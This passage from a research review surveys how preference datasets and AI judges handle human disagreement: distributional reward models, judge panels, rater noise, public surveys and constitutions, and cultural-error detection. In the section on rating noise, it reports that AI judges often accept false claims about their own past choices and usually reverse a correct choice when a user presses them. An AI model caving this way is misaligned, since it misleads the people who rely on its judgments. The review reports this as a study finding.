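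On MultiPref, ordinary Bradley–Terry models scored 0.458 when trained on majority labels and 0.438 when trained on every label, both below chance. The mean-and-variance model scored 0.615. It was also just as good at predicting which response annotators preferred (66.4%, against 66.3% for the majority-label model). On HelpSteer2, the mean-and-variance model scored 0.582, and a model that predicted how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5 scored 0.648.

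An earlier mean-and-variance method by Siththaranjan and colleagues scored 0.549 on MultiPref, but its accuracy on preferences fell to 53.3%. It does not use ties or preference strength, and it treats the two rewards as independent. The newer method's gain therefore came partly from using information that developers often discard.

An AUROC of 0.615 is too low to classify individual pairs reliably, but such a model can still pick out extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2 score-predicting model to rank prompts from WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests scored by an AI judge, and read the 50 it ranked most divisive. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge always preferred compliance. In six ambiguous cases, a model asked for clarification, and it lost in five of them. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from general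 benchmarks. The benchmarks would then stop penalising cautious models, but they would no longer measure performance on the questions that divide people.

### Whether newer judges can predict disagreement

Another approach is to ask a language model what percentage of people would choose each answer. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on HelpSteer2 and on datasets of hate speech and emotion. They compared ordinary chat models with DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Asking for a percentage worked much better than sampling ten answers and counting how often each appeared.

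On a random HelpSteer2 sample, neither ordinary models nor reasoning models could reliably predict which responses would divide people. The researchers measured disagreement on each item as the variance of the human labels, p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who gave a positive label. This variance is highest at an even split. The correlation between predicted and actual variance averaged 0.14 for ordinary models, 0.18 when these models reasoned in writing first, and 0.14 for reasoning models. The best single result without worked examples in the prompt was 0.23.

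On the most contested items from all five datasets, the reasoning models did better than ordinary models in only 18% of matched comparisons. In a sample of the models' reasoning on hate speech and emotion, the researchers found that reasoning models usually treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while ordinary models more often took people's different backgrounds into account. Increasing model size improved predictions of the majority label more than predictions of disagreement.

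A model could do well on the test of contested items by always answering 50%. The test includes only items where between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority, so that answer would never be off by more than 17 percentage points. On HelpSteer2, ordinary models that reasoned in writing were off by 20 points on average and reasoning models by 24. A small model trained on human labels was off by only nine, but its predictions on the random sample had almost no correlation with human variance (0.003), so it probably did well on the contested items by answering close to 50%.

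These models date from early 2025 or before, but the result fits other evidence. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found at most a weak correlation between the spread of an AI judge's scores and human disagreement on 961 comparisons from MT-Bench, another chatbot benchmark.

Some newer results are more favourable. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), three people and several models answered questions about court opinions, with "Unknown/Hard to Say" as an option. The models chose that option more often when the people agreed less. For most models, the most common mismatch was choosing it when an annotator gave a definite answer, which is the opposite of flattening disagreement. Having an explicit option to express doubt may have helped.

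*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that, in the studies where human coders were more reliable, 13 models agreed with a held-out human coder 89% of the time on clear texts and 66% on ambiguous ones. The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement comes from the texts rather than from faults in the models. However, agreement would drop in this way for any method that gives each text a single label, so the drop isn't evidence that a model can identify contested texts.

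### Why AI judges disagree with one another

AI judges also disagree with one another, and their disagreements could be useful if they resembled people's. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. They wanted to know whether judges choose different winners because they find different qualities in the responses or weight the same qualities differently.

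Much of the disagreement came from judges giving different weight to the same attributes. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. For one pair of home workout plans, 19 judges split 11–8 over which was better. All 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view on insight found plan A more insightful.

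Cao and colleagues described each judge's priorities with a logistic model:

P(judge chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …))

Each d records which response has more of an attribute, each w is the weight the judge gives that attribute, and b is a constant. Suppose plan A shows more insight (+1) but less specificity (−1) than the alternative, and b is 0. A judge with weights of 2 for insight and 1 for specificity chooses A 73% of the time. With the weights reversed, it chooses A 27% of the time. In the study, each judge's weights were stable when fitted on different halves of the data but varied between judges. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

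In a small human study of 23 selected pairs, seven people also agreed on more of the attribute comparisons (92.3%) than of the overall verdicts (62.1%). This fits Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy, in which annotators can see that one response is longer and still disagree about whether that is good.

The averages are high, but when judges chose different winners, they agreed on only 64.2% of comparisons of factual accuracy. The 85.9% figure excludes two judges with severe position bias and any comparison where a judge changed its answer when the responses swapped places.

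A developer can use this approach to change a judge's priorities without retraining it. Cao and colleagues kept the attribute comparisons fixed and learned new weights from each dataset's reference labels, which came from people, AI models or benchmark criteria. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97% on new pairs, and all 21 judges improved. The same method could give a judge separate weights for different groups of people, but the experiment fitted one standard per dataset and did not test whether several sets of weights would reproduce disagreement among people.

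### Panels of AI judges

A panel of different AI judges seems an obvious way to restore variety. How much it adds depends on how far the judges' errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged each item. In two of its three datasets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

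effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

If φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, measured against the human majority, then k judges are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. On one dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was worth 2.35 and 2.48 votes on the other two datasets, while human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 across the three. On pairs of responses from RewardBench, the panel was worth 2.0 votes.

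Overlapping errors matter less if the aim is to recover the spread of opinion, not just the majority answer. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested how well AI judges do this on the same three tasks. A panel of 32 judges estimated the human label distribution about as accurately as a random sample of 2.3 to 3.8 people would. Adding more judges would have improved the estimate very little.

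As in the study by Amin and colleagues, matching a few people is a low standard because so small a sample is unreliable. But many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so a large panel of AI judges could still reveal more about disagreement than existing human data. Li and colleagues also found that a panel can score higher on a measure of diversity yet be worse at recovering the distribution of human judgments.

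Some of the disagreement within a panel of AI judges comes from mechanical biases. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from four open model families and found that each favoured responses from its own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Reversing the order of the responses reversed the verdict in 55.4% of cases. A panel can therefore split over a pair on which people would all agree. Replacing a panel balanced across families with a different mix of judges changed 18.5% of the outcomes.

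Mixing models does not necessarily help either. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), AI judges predicted the results of A/B tests. Sixteen votes from one model were equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes, and panels that mixed two models did little better. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in AI responses, found that a majority vote of eight untrained judges matched human labels less often than one small judge trained on human preferences did.

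### Simulating individual raters

A developer can ask one model to imitate each person, rather than rely on different models to resemble different people. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who chose response A, response B or neutral. The researchers gave a model up to eight of a person's earlier judgments, in some versions with the person's spoken explanations, and had it predict that person's other choices.

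The explanations helped most. With eight explained examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. But averaged over all the versions tested, the method was not significantly better than always predicting the person's most frequent answer.

Items where a person disagreed with the majority of annotators are a stricter test, because a model that always predicts the majority gets all of them wrong. The simulated judges predicted the person's answer on 36–37% of these items, compared with the 33% expected from picking one of the three options at random. On this measure, the simulations captured little of how a person's judgments differed from the majority's.

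It is unclear how much better a simulation could do, because a person might not give the same answer twice. He and colleagues did not ask their annotators to judge the same pairs again later, which would have shown how predictable each person is. They did find that, among ten people who did both tasks, those who often chose neutral on one also tended to choose it on the other (a correlation of 0.73).

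### Whether human disagreement is partly noise

If people answer the same question differently on different occasions, some of the disagreement that AI judges fail to reproduce may not reflect opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should check for this before deciding how to combine or represent preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. Others form a preference on the spot, and the wording of the question can change it.

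Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, one annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, another annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of equivalent PluriHarms prompts, 70.8% of people's ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

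Annotators who were less consistent than the median also rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The smaller group's verdicts are not necessarily better, because someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, and a filter for consistency can remove lenient people along with careless ones.

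Most of this evidence concerns scores, which vary partly because people use a 100-point scale differently from day to day. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes more direct, and that preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better. Diverging pairs are less likely to include a clearly better response.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students judge pairs of responses by choosing the better one and, at another time, by rating each response separately. The same student's two verdicts on a pair matched 60% of the time, while the verdicts of two students who both compared the pair directly matched 59% of the time. Changing the format therefore altered the verdicts about as often as changing the person did. The pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format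 overlapped little with the pairs that caused it in the other (0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1).

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the page secretly showed the rejected response as their choice. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the response they had rejected. This suggests that many people were not strongly attached to their choices, but it does not prove that the choices were arbitrary, since some explanations still fitted the response the person had originally chosen.

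AI judges can also accept a false account of their own choices. Wu told 15 of them that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine of the judges almost always corrected the mistake when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time with that reasoning present and 51.7% of the time without it. When a user pressed the judges to change a correctly reported choice, the typical judge did so 91.4% of the time.

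### What repeat ratings could show

Suppose 80% of labels on a pair favour response A and 20% favour B. A fifth of people may firmly prefer B, or everyone may lean toward A but pick B one time in five. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by asking the same people again, but not from one judgment per person.

Let S be how often a person gives the same answer on two occasions, and D how often two different people agree. If each person's two answers are independent draws from a fixed tendency, the share of disagreement that reflects stable differences between people is

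stable share = (S − D) / (1 − D)

In the example, D is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. If a fifth of people always choose B and the rest always choose A, S is 100% and the stable share is 1. If everyone chooses A 80% of the time, S is also 68% and the stable share is 0. If people repeat their answers 84% of the time, S is 84% and the stable share is 0.5. The Dsouza and Kovatchev figures can't be used in this formula because the format changed between the two occasions.

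Repeat ratings work best when enough time passes for people to forget their first answers, because remembering an answer makes a preference look more stable than it is. Swapping the order of the responses the second time helps identify people who favour a response because of where it appears. Rewording the prompt shows whether a preference depends on surface details.

These checks would miss some problems. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that two people can each be consistent while answering different questions, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean supportive. Detecting this requires asking annotators how they understood the instructions or comparing their answers across many items.

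Lasting changes in people's mood or attention could also be mistaken for stable preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under sustained stress may come to prefer different responses. For example, if strained annotators chose the more soothing reply 70% of the time and rested ones 50%, a dataset with 80% of its labels from strained annotators would favor the soothing reply about 66% of the time. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would not correct this. The paper includes a plan for testing the hypothesis but no evidence yet that the effect occurs. Repeating judgments under different workloads would be one way to look for it.

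Ghafouri and colleagues note that most widely used preference datasets contain too few repeated items for such tests and suggest adding a small repeated subset. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the divergence in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 would remain if the same annotators judged the same pairs again.

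## Large public samples: what people ask for, and what models and written rules favour

Most of the human labels described so far came from annotators judging texts researchers had picked. Some studies instead ask large numbers of people how an AI model should behave. Participants answer in their own words or choose among responses that express different values. Researchers then compare these answers with what models write by default or with the written rules that some AI judges apply.

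### What people say they want

The PRISM dataset (Kirk et al., 2024) covers 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers across 75 countries, including census-representative samples from the US and the UK. Before participants talked to any models, one survey question asked them to imagine instructing an AI model and to write two to five sentences on how it should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted the answers by the values they mention.

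No other value passed 23%, while truthfulness was requested by 49% of people. Most of these people used only a word such as "factual" or "accurate", but those who said more meant different things. Some wanted all sides of a question so that they could form their own opinion. Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group mentioned science or peer review. Some wanted knowledge even when it is unpopular, which can conflict with relying on experts.

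If a user asks whether a popular diet works, one response might report what most nutrition researchers think, while another sets out the competing views and leaves the decision to the user. Each response is truthful by a different definition. An AI judge told to choose the more truthful response has to apply one of these definitions, and its label doesn't record which.

The respondents disagreed on other values. Of the 229 who mentioned how human a model should seem, 57% wanted it to seem human and 33% did not. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, the limits on what a model will say, 65% were in favour and 23% were against. Many people also attached conditions that a label on a single pair of responses cannot record, such as "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked".

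Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for a friendly or caring model, and people with graduate degrees were 10.7 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. The researchers treat these results as hypotheses for later work, because they tested many combinations without making predictions first. The answers averaged only 40 words, so people probably left out things they wanted but took for granted. Sorting the answers also involved judgment, and two people who coded the same 10% sample agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.49).

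People's choices can also differ from what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error, and in two cases the participant had picked the response with the most errors. Two cases are very few, but they show how an AI judge that detects factual errors could disagree with a person's label and still follow their stated preference for accuracy.

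### Choosing between values in five countries

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom". Each person saw 20 of them and chose among four short responses to each. One response was the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers selected the other three to express opposite values and a balance between them.

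Most of the prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

- Traditional values stress religion, family and deference to authority, while secular-rational values stress reason and openness to social change.
- Survival values stress economic and physical security, while self-expression values stress individual autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

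A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's average scores gave their position on the two dimensions. In every country, positions varied widely around a centre near the balanced point. The five countries looked similar, although the same dimensions separate countries clearly in the World Values Survey. The researchers suspect the countries looked similar because the prompts were everyday and non-political.

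The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each. GPT-4o, acting as judge, compared every answer with the balanced response that people had seen. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational, self-expression quadrant. French, Italian and Portuguese answers leaned the same way but varied more, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

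The models' English scores aligned with 41% of people's scores, meaning that 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. This figure describes how much of the human range the models cover, not how often people would choose the models' answers. If people's scores were symmetric around the balanced point and the two dimensions were unrelated, any single quadrant would contain about a quarter of people.

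The 41% figure also leaves out every case where a person chose the default Llama response. People chose it 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Many people therefore liked what the model already writes, at least when the alternatives were written to express particular values. The researchers excluded choices of the default because it usually leaned secular or toward self-expression, which gave that side two of the four options. Including those choices shifted people's scores toward self-expression, though a substantial share stayed on the survival side, and scores on the other dimension remained balanced.

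Excluding the default also leaves few choices per person. If the prompts divide about evenly between the two dimensions, each person saw around seven on each, and an American who chose the default 61% of the time would have about three left per dimension. With so few choices, even random choosing would produce widely spread scores, so part of the spread within each country is probably chance. The balanced averages are more reliable, and they show that, apart from the default, people as a whole chose traditional responses about as often as secular ones.

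The AI judge makes the results for the models somewhat uncertain. It was 80–84% accurate on the traditional–secular dimension and 88–91% accurate on the other dimension. The researchers measured its accuracy on the survey's short responses, but the models' free answers could be much longer. The judge also had to pick one response as more secular, even when the difference had little to do with values.

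### Preferences that no candidate expresses

The survey measured what models write, which may differ from what they choose as AI judges. Studies that compare AI judges with local raters test those choices directly. But what models write still affects preference labels, because models usually write the candidate responses, and neither a person nor an AI judge can choose a response that isn't among them.

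Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, a religious annotator can only choose the clearest or kindest, and an AI judge may well choose the same one. Agreement between them would then be high, even though neither label reflects what matters most to the annotator, which is whether the reply is religious or secular.

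Developers usually produce candidates by sampling the same model several times with some randomness, known as temperature sampling. In sets of four responses produced this way, the share containing at least one traditional response averaged 15% across models. For survival values it was 30%. If each response has the same independent chance t of being traditional, then

chance of at least one in four = 1 − (1 − t)⁴

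and a result of 15% means that t is about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 responses per prompt to include a traditional one 60% of the time. The real number would be higher, because some prompts produce traditional responses less often than others.

Negatively correlated sampling makes each response less likely to resemble the others in its set. The researchers did this by instructing a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", ordinary sampling from GPT-4o gave four versions of "Of course! What's on your mind?" With the new instruction, one response praised slowing down and another suggested spending five minutes on the task.

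To test whether the candidates affect what a model can learn, the researchers trained models on PRISM prompts using AI preference labels. They told a GPT-4o judge which value to favour, had it label the candidates, and later used the same judge to compare the trained model with the original. These are the trained model's win rates for Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization:

| Value the judge favoured | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, negatively correlated sampling |
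|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

With ordinary candidate responses, a judge that always favoured traditional values hardly changed the model. Drawing the candidates from 21 different models helped only a little, because those models wrote similar responses. Negatively correlated candidates did much better across all the fine-tuning methods, with win rates between 55% and 96%. They helped less when the researchers put ten labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. For survival values, that method gave the 8B model a win rate of 43% with negatively correlated candidates, compared with 49% with the 21 models' responses.

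Using the same judge for labelling and testing suits this experiment, which aimed to check whether the trained models pick up a known preference. It does not show that people would find those models better. The researchers tested only two dimensions and acknowledge that the method may work less well for other kinds of preference. What counts as "diverse values" still depends on the model that writes the candidates.

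They used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons, with one annotator per prompt. Community Alignment's annotators are less representative than the survey sample. All needed some English, and in the US about 77% had completed a degree or other post-secondary education. The researchers provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

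### Principles chosen by the public

More varied candidates give an AI judge more to choose from, but someone still has to decide what the judge should look for. Researchers wrote the principles for Constitutional AI, but in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had members of the public write them. The project was a collaboration between Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit.

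The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, irrelevant statements and other unusable ones, 275 remained.

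Polis sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

consensus = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

They kept statements scoring above about 0.723, the score a statement gets when 85% of each of two groups agrees. A statement that everyone in group A and 70% of group B supports scores only 0.70 and misses the cutoff, even if group A is much larger and about 90% of all participants agree. Because a small group can block a statement that most people support, the formula is stricter than the "kind of majority rule" described in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). A minority spread across both groups can't block statements this way, because the formula protects only groups that vote differently.

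Participants mostly agreed with one another. On the median statement, the gap between the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" was 75 percentage points. But they were voting on general statements, and Huang and colleagues note that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it. Filtering by consensus score also removes the most divisive statements, so the final list contains little about the questions on which people differ.

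About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution also appear in the one Anthropic used for its Claude models. The public's version puts more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also describes what a model should do more often than what it should avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two scored almost equally on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Human raters found them about equally helpful but slightly favoured the standard model on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The public model showed less social bias than the standard model in all nine categories tested, and the difference was particularly large for disability.

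On OpinionQA, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of every US political group than the standard model's were. The researchers think the public model more often declined to give political opinions because the public had asked for impartiality. A model can therefore follow the public's instructions more closely while its survey answers resemble the public's less. This makes it harder to use opinion surveys to judge whether AI labels represent people, since people may not want a model to share their opinions.

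The public chose the principles, but a feedback model had to interpret them for every pair of responses. The study did not measure whether the feedback model's labels followed the principles, and *C3AI* (2025) points out that researchers had yet to examine how closely a trained model follows any particular principle. Participants also did not say which principle should take priority when two conflict. The experiment produced research models, and the paper reports no change to the constitution of Anthropic's commercial models.

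### Comparing the public's rankings with OpenAI's rules

*Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) tested written rules more directly. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked responses, then an AI judge ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. About a third of the participants lived in the US, and all could read English. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Each prompt had four candidate responses, including three written to cover a range of opinions, which partly avoided the problem of candidates being all alike.

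People agreed with the rankings of the judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. These are largely questions about what a model should be allowed to say, which also divided people in PRISM.

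An average agreement of 80% can describe very different situations. Four in five people might side with the judge on every comparison. Or everyone might agree with it on 60% of comparisons and split evenly on the other 40%, in which case the judge gives a single answer to many questions on which the public has no majority view. Comparing the figure with how often participants agreed with each other would help show how much the judge could improve.

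The 80% also can't be attributed entirely to the Model Spec. OpenAI notes that the judge had already been trained on data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied the rules. Having the same model rank the responses without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributes.

The team used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and kept the suggestions that brought the judge's rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed that people wanted a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Neither method included asking participants whether they supported the new wording.

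After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the proposals informed by the public's rankings and rejected or postponed others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), it changed the rules on political content for broad audiences, but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular groups. OpenAI explained that people who judge one response at a time may not consider wider risks, such as mass political persuasion.

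The study looked for preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to later research. OpenAI released the data, which HyperAI's *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset* lists as 18,384 evaluations of 1,078 prompts. That is about 17 per prompt, enough to show roughly where people disagreed. In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) paired contested prompts with scoring criteria learned from the crowd, to show which response people preferred and why. Scores based on these criteria predicted rankings that the method had not used.

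### When several responses are acceptable

All these comparisons require choosing the best response, although people may find more than one acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Malaysia. If a user asks when the country became independent, "1957" is correct for the Federation of Malaya. But "1963", when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia, may be more meaningful to someone in Sabah or Sarawak. Labelling one answer as preferred trains a reward model to score the other lower.

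The study is much smaller than the others, with 20 participants from Malay, Chinese, Indian and several indigenous backgrounds. The researchers based 107 prompts on topics from Malaysian websites and used three language models to write the responses. For each prompt, three people marked each of the three responses as acceptable or not and gave a short reason.

For 79% of the prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one response with majority support. For a prompt about using the Malay language in a private company, all three people accepted practical workplace advice. Two also accepted a response about the tension between national identity and business norms, which would count as a loss under a single-winner label.

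The 79% figure is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If every verdict were an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, the probability that at least two of three people accept a given response would be

3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ ≈ 0.72

If three responses each independently had a 72% chance of majority support, about 80% of prompts would have at least two with majority support. The observed share is therefore what one would expect from the overall acceptance rate alone. It shows that people often found several responses acceptable, but not that the discarded ones represented different cultural viewpoints. The evidence for that comes from the written reasons, and the researchers present a few examples of these.

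For 41% of the prompts, two or more responses tied for the most support, so an arbitrary rule determined the winner. This may help explain why response A won 57 prompts and response B only 36, even though people accepted B slightly more often than A overall (220 times versus 212).

Chua and colleagues argue that recruiting more people, or more diverse people, would not solve the problem if developers still reduced their verdicts to one winner. The choice of raters also matters. They cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported ethnic-based privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment. Among young Malays, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians preferred equal treatment. In their own study, they assigned raters to prompts at random, so a question about Sabah could have gone to three people with no connection to the state.

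## AI judges compared with local raters on cultural appropriateness

People who grew up in a place can often tell when a response is culturally inappropriate there, even if its facts are correct. Several recent studies asked local people to rate AI-written text or AI-generated images, then gave the same material to AI judges. Sometimes the AI judge's rating differs from the local raters' because it lacks knowledge that most local people have, such as what a scent or a dish signifies. Supplying that knowledge could correct the label. In other cases, two cultures value the same thing differently, and the AI judge's rating matches only one of them. More facts can't resolve that difference, so the developer has to decide whose judgment the label should follow.

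### Errors that local readers notice

*JuICE* (2026) measures how well AI judges find cultural mistakes in everyday writing. Three language models wrote 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice about life in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in each country's main language. Two native speakers from a group of 44 independently marked the cultural and linguistic errors in each response, and two AI judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, did the same. One native speaker then checked the other's marks, and both checked the AI judges' marks. The researchers kept an error only if everyone who checked it agreed, which left 7,470 errors.

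One Indonesian story described the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, but many Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and spirits. A story set in Bangladesh put its character in a coffee shop, when a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. The researchers call such errors "thick", a term from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, because recognising them takes interpretation. Thick errors include wrong connotations, misplaced generalisations, missing context, clashing cultural elements and an unsuitable tone. Factual errors and simple language mistakes are "thin" errors.

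Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors that human annotators marked, 39.1% of those Gemini marked and 24.0% of those GPT marked. But Gemini marked an average of 4.9 errors per response and the annotators 2.3, so Gemini could still have marked more thick errors than they did. Checking whether AI judges and people mark the same errors gives clearer evidence that the judges miss what people notice.

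The researchers tested ten further models on this. Recall is the share of the listed errors that a judge finds, and precision is the share of its marks that match a listed error. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best F1 score, 0.51, with 55% recall and 46% precision. The list of errors includes some that AI judges had found, so recall is higher than it would be on human findings alone. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had marked. Missing context was the hardest category. Across the whole list, the six best judges found 19–31% of missing-context errors, compared with 38–69% of factual errors about a culture.

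Low precision is weaker evidence against the judges, because the list of errors is incomplete. When people checked the marks, they confirmed 84–93% of those made by GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, depending on the country and language, but only 64–87% of those made by another person. Some of the newer judges' apparent false alarms may therefore be real errors that nobody had listed. But people might accept an error more readily once someone has explained it. A fairer comparison for the 48% would be the share of the errors one person marked that a second person also marks without help.

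Fact-checking did not solve the problem. When the researchers had a model extract the cultural claims from each response and check them, it reached an F1 of 0.20 with Wikipedia as evidence and 0.12 with Google Search. One response correctly defined *han*, a Korean concept of collective grief and sorrow, but used it as a term for mourning the dead. Search results supported the definition, but Korean annotators objected that *han* is far broader than funeral grief.

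Defining the types of error in the prompt and giving examples raised Gemma 4 31B's recall from 34% to 39% but lowered its precision from 60% to 52%, so its F1 rose only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.44. Recall improved more for thick errors (6.8 points) than for thin ones (4.5 points). When the examples showed only thin errors, recall fell in four of the five thick categories. Giving a judge only examples of factual mistakes could therefore make it worse at noticing other cultural errors.

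The reference group is young and mostly from universities. Eight of the ten Korean annotators were under 25, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshi annotators were men, so older or rural readers might mark different errors. The task is also harder than giving a preference label, since a judge can pick the better of two stories without finding every mistake in either.

### Knowledge that the judge lacks

A judge can miss gaps in knowledge when the writing is fluent. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, built 296 questions from community sources with Igbo speakers in Nigeria. One asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. Llama 3.3 70B answered 99% of the questions correctly in English with four options to choose from. The researchers then had eight models explain their answers to 59 of the questions, and a native speaker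 scored the explanations from 0 to 2 on several criteria.

An AI judge scored the same explanations and closely matched the native speaker on language quality, with a weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.83. For cultural accuracy, kappa was 0.11. The judge's average accuracy score was 0.57, while the native speaker's was 0.05. Only one native speaker scored the explanations, and a second might have been more generous. But the close match on language makes it unlikely that generally unreliable scoring or misuse of the scale by the judge explains the gap.

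AI judges do much better when they have a written norm to apply. In *The Culture Within* (2026), three annotators and two AI judges, Gemma and Qwen, decided whether responses followed a documented cultural norm. Each judge agreed with about 86% of the human labels, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.73. The judges were stricter than the humans in most of the disagreements, but each judge had only about 15.

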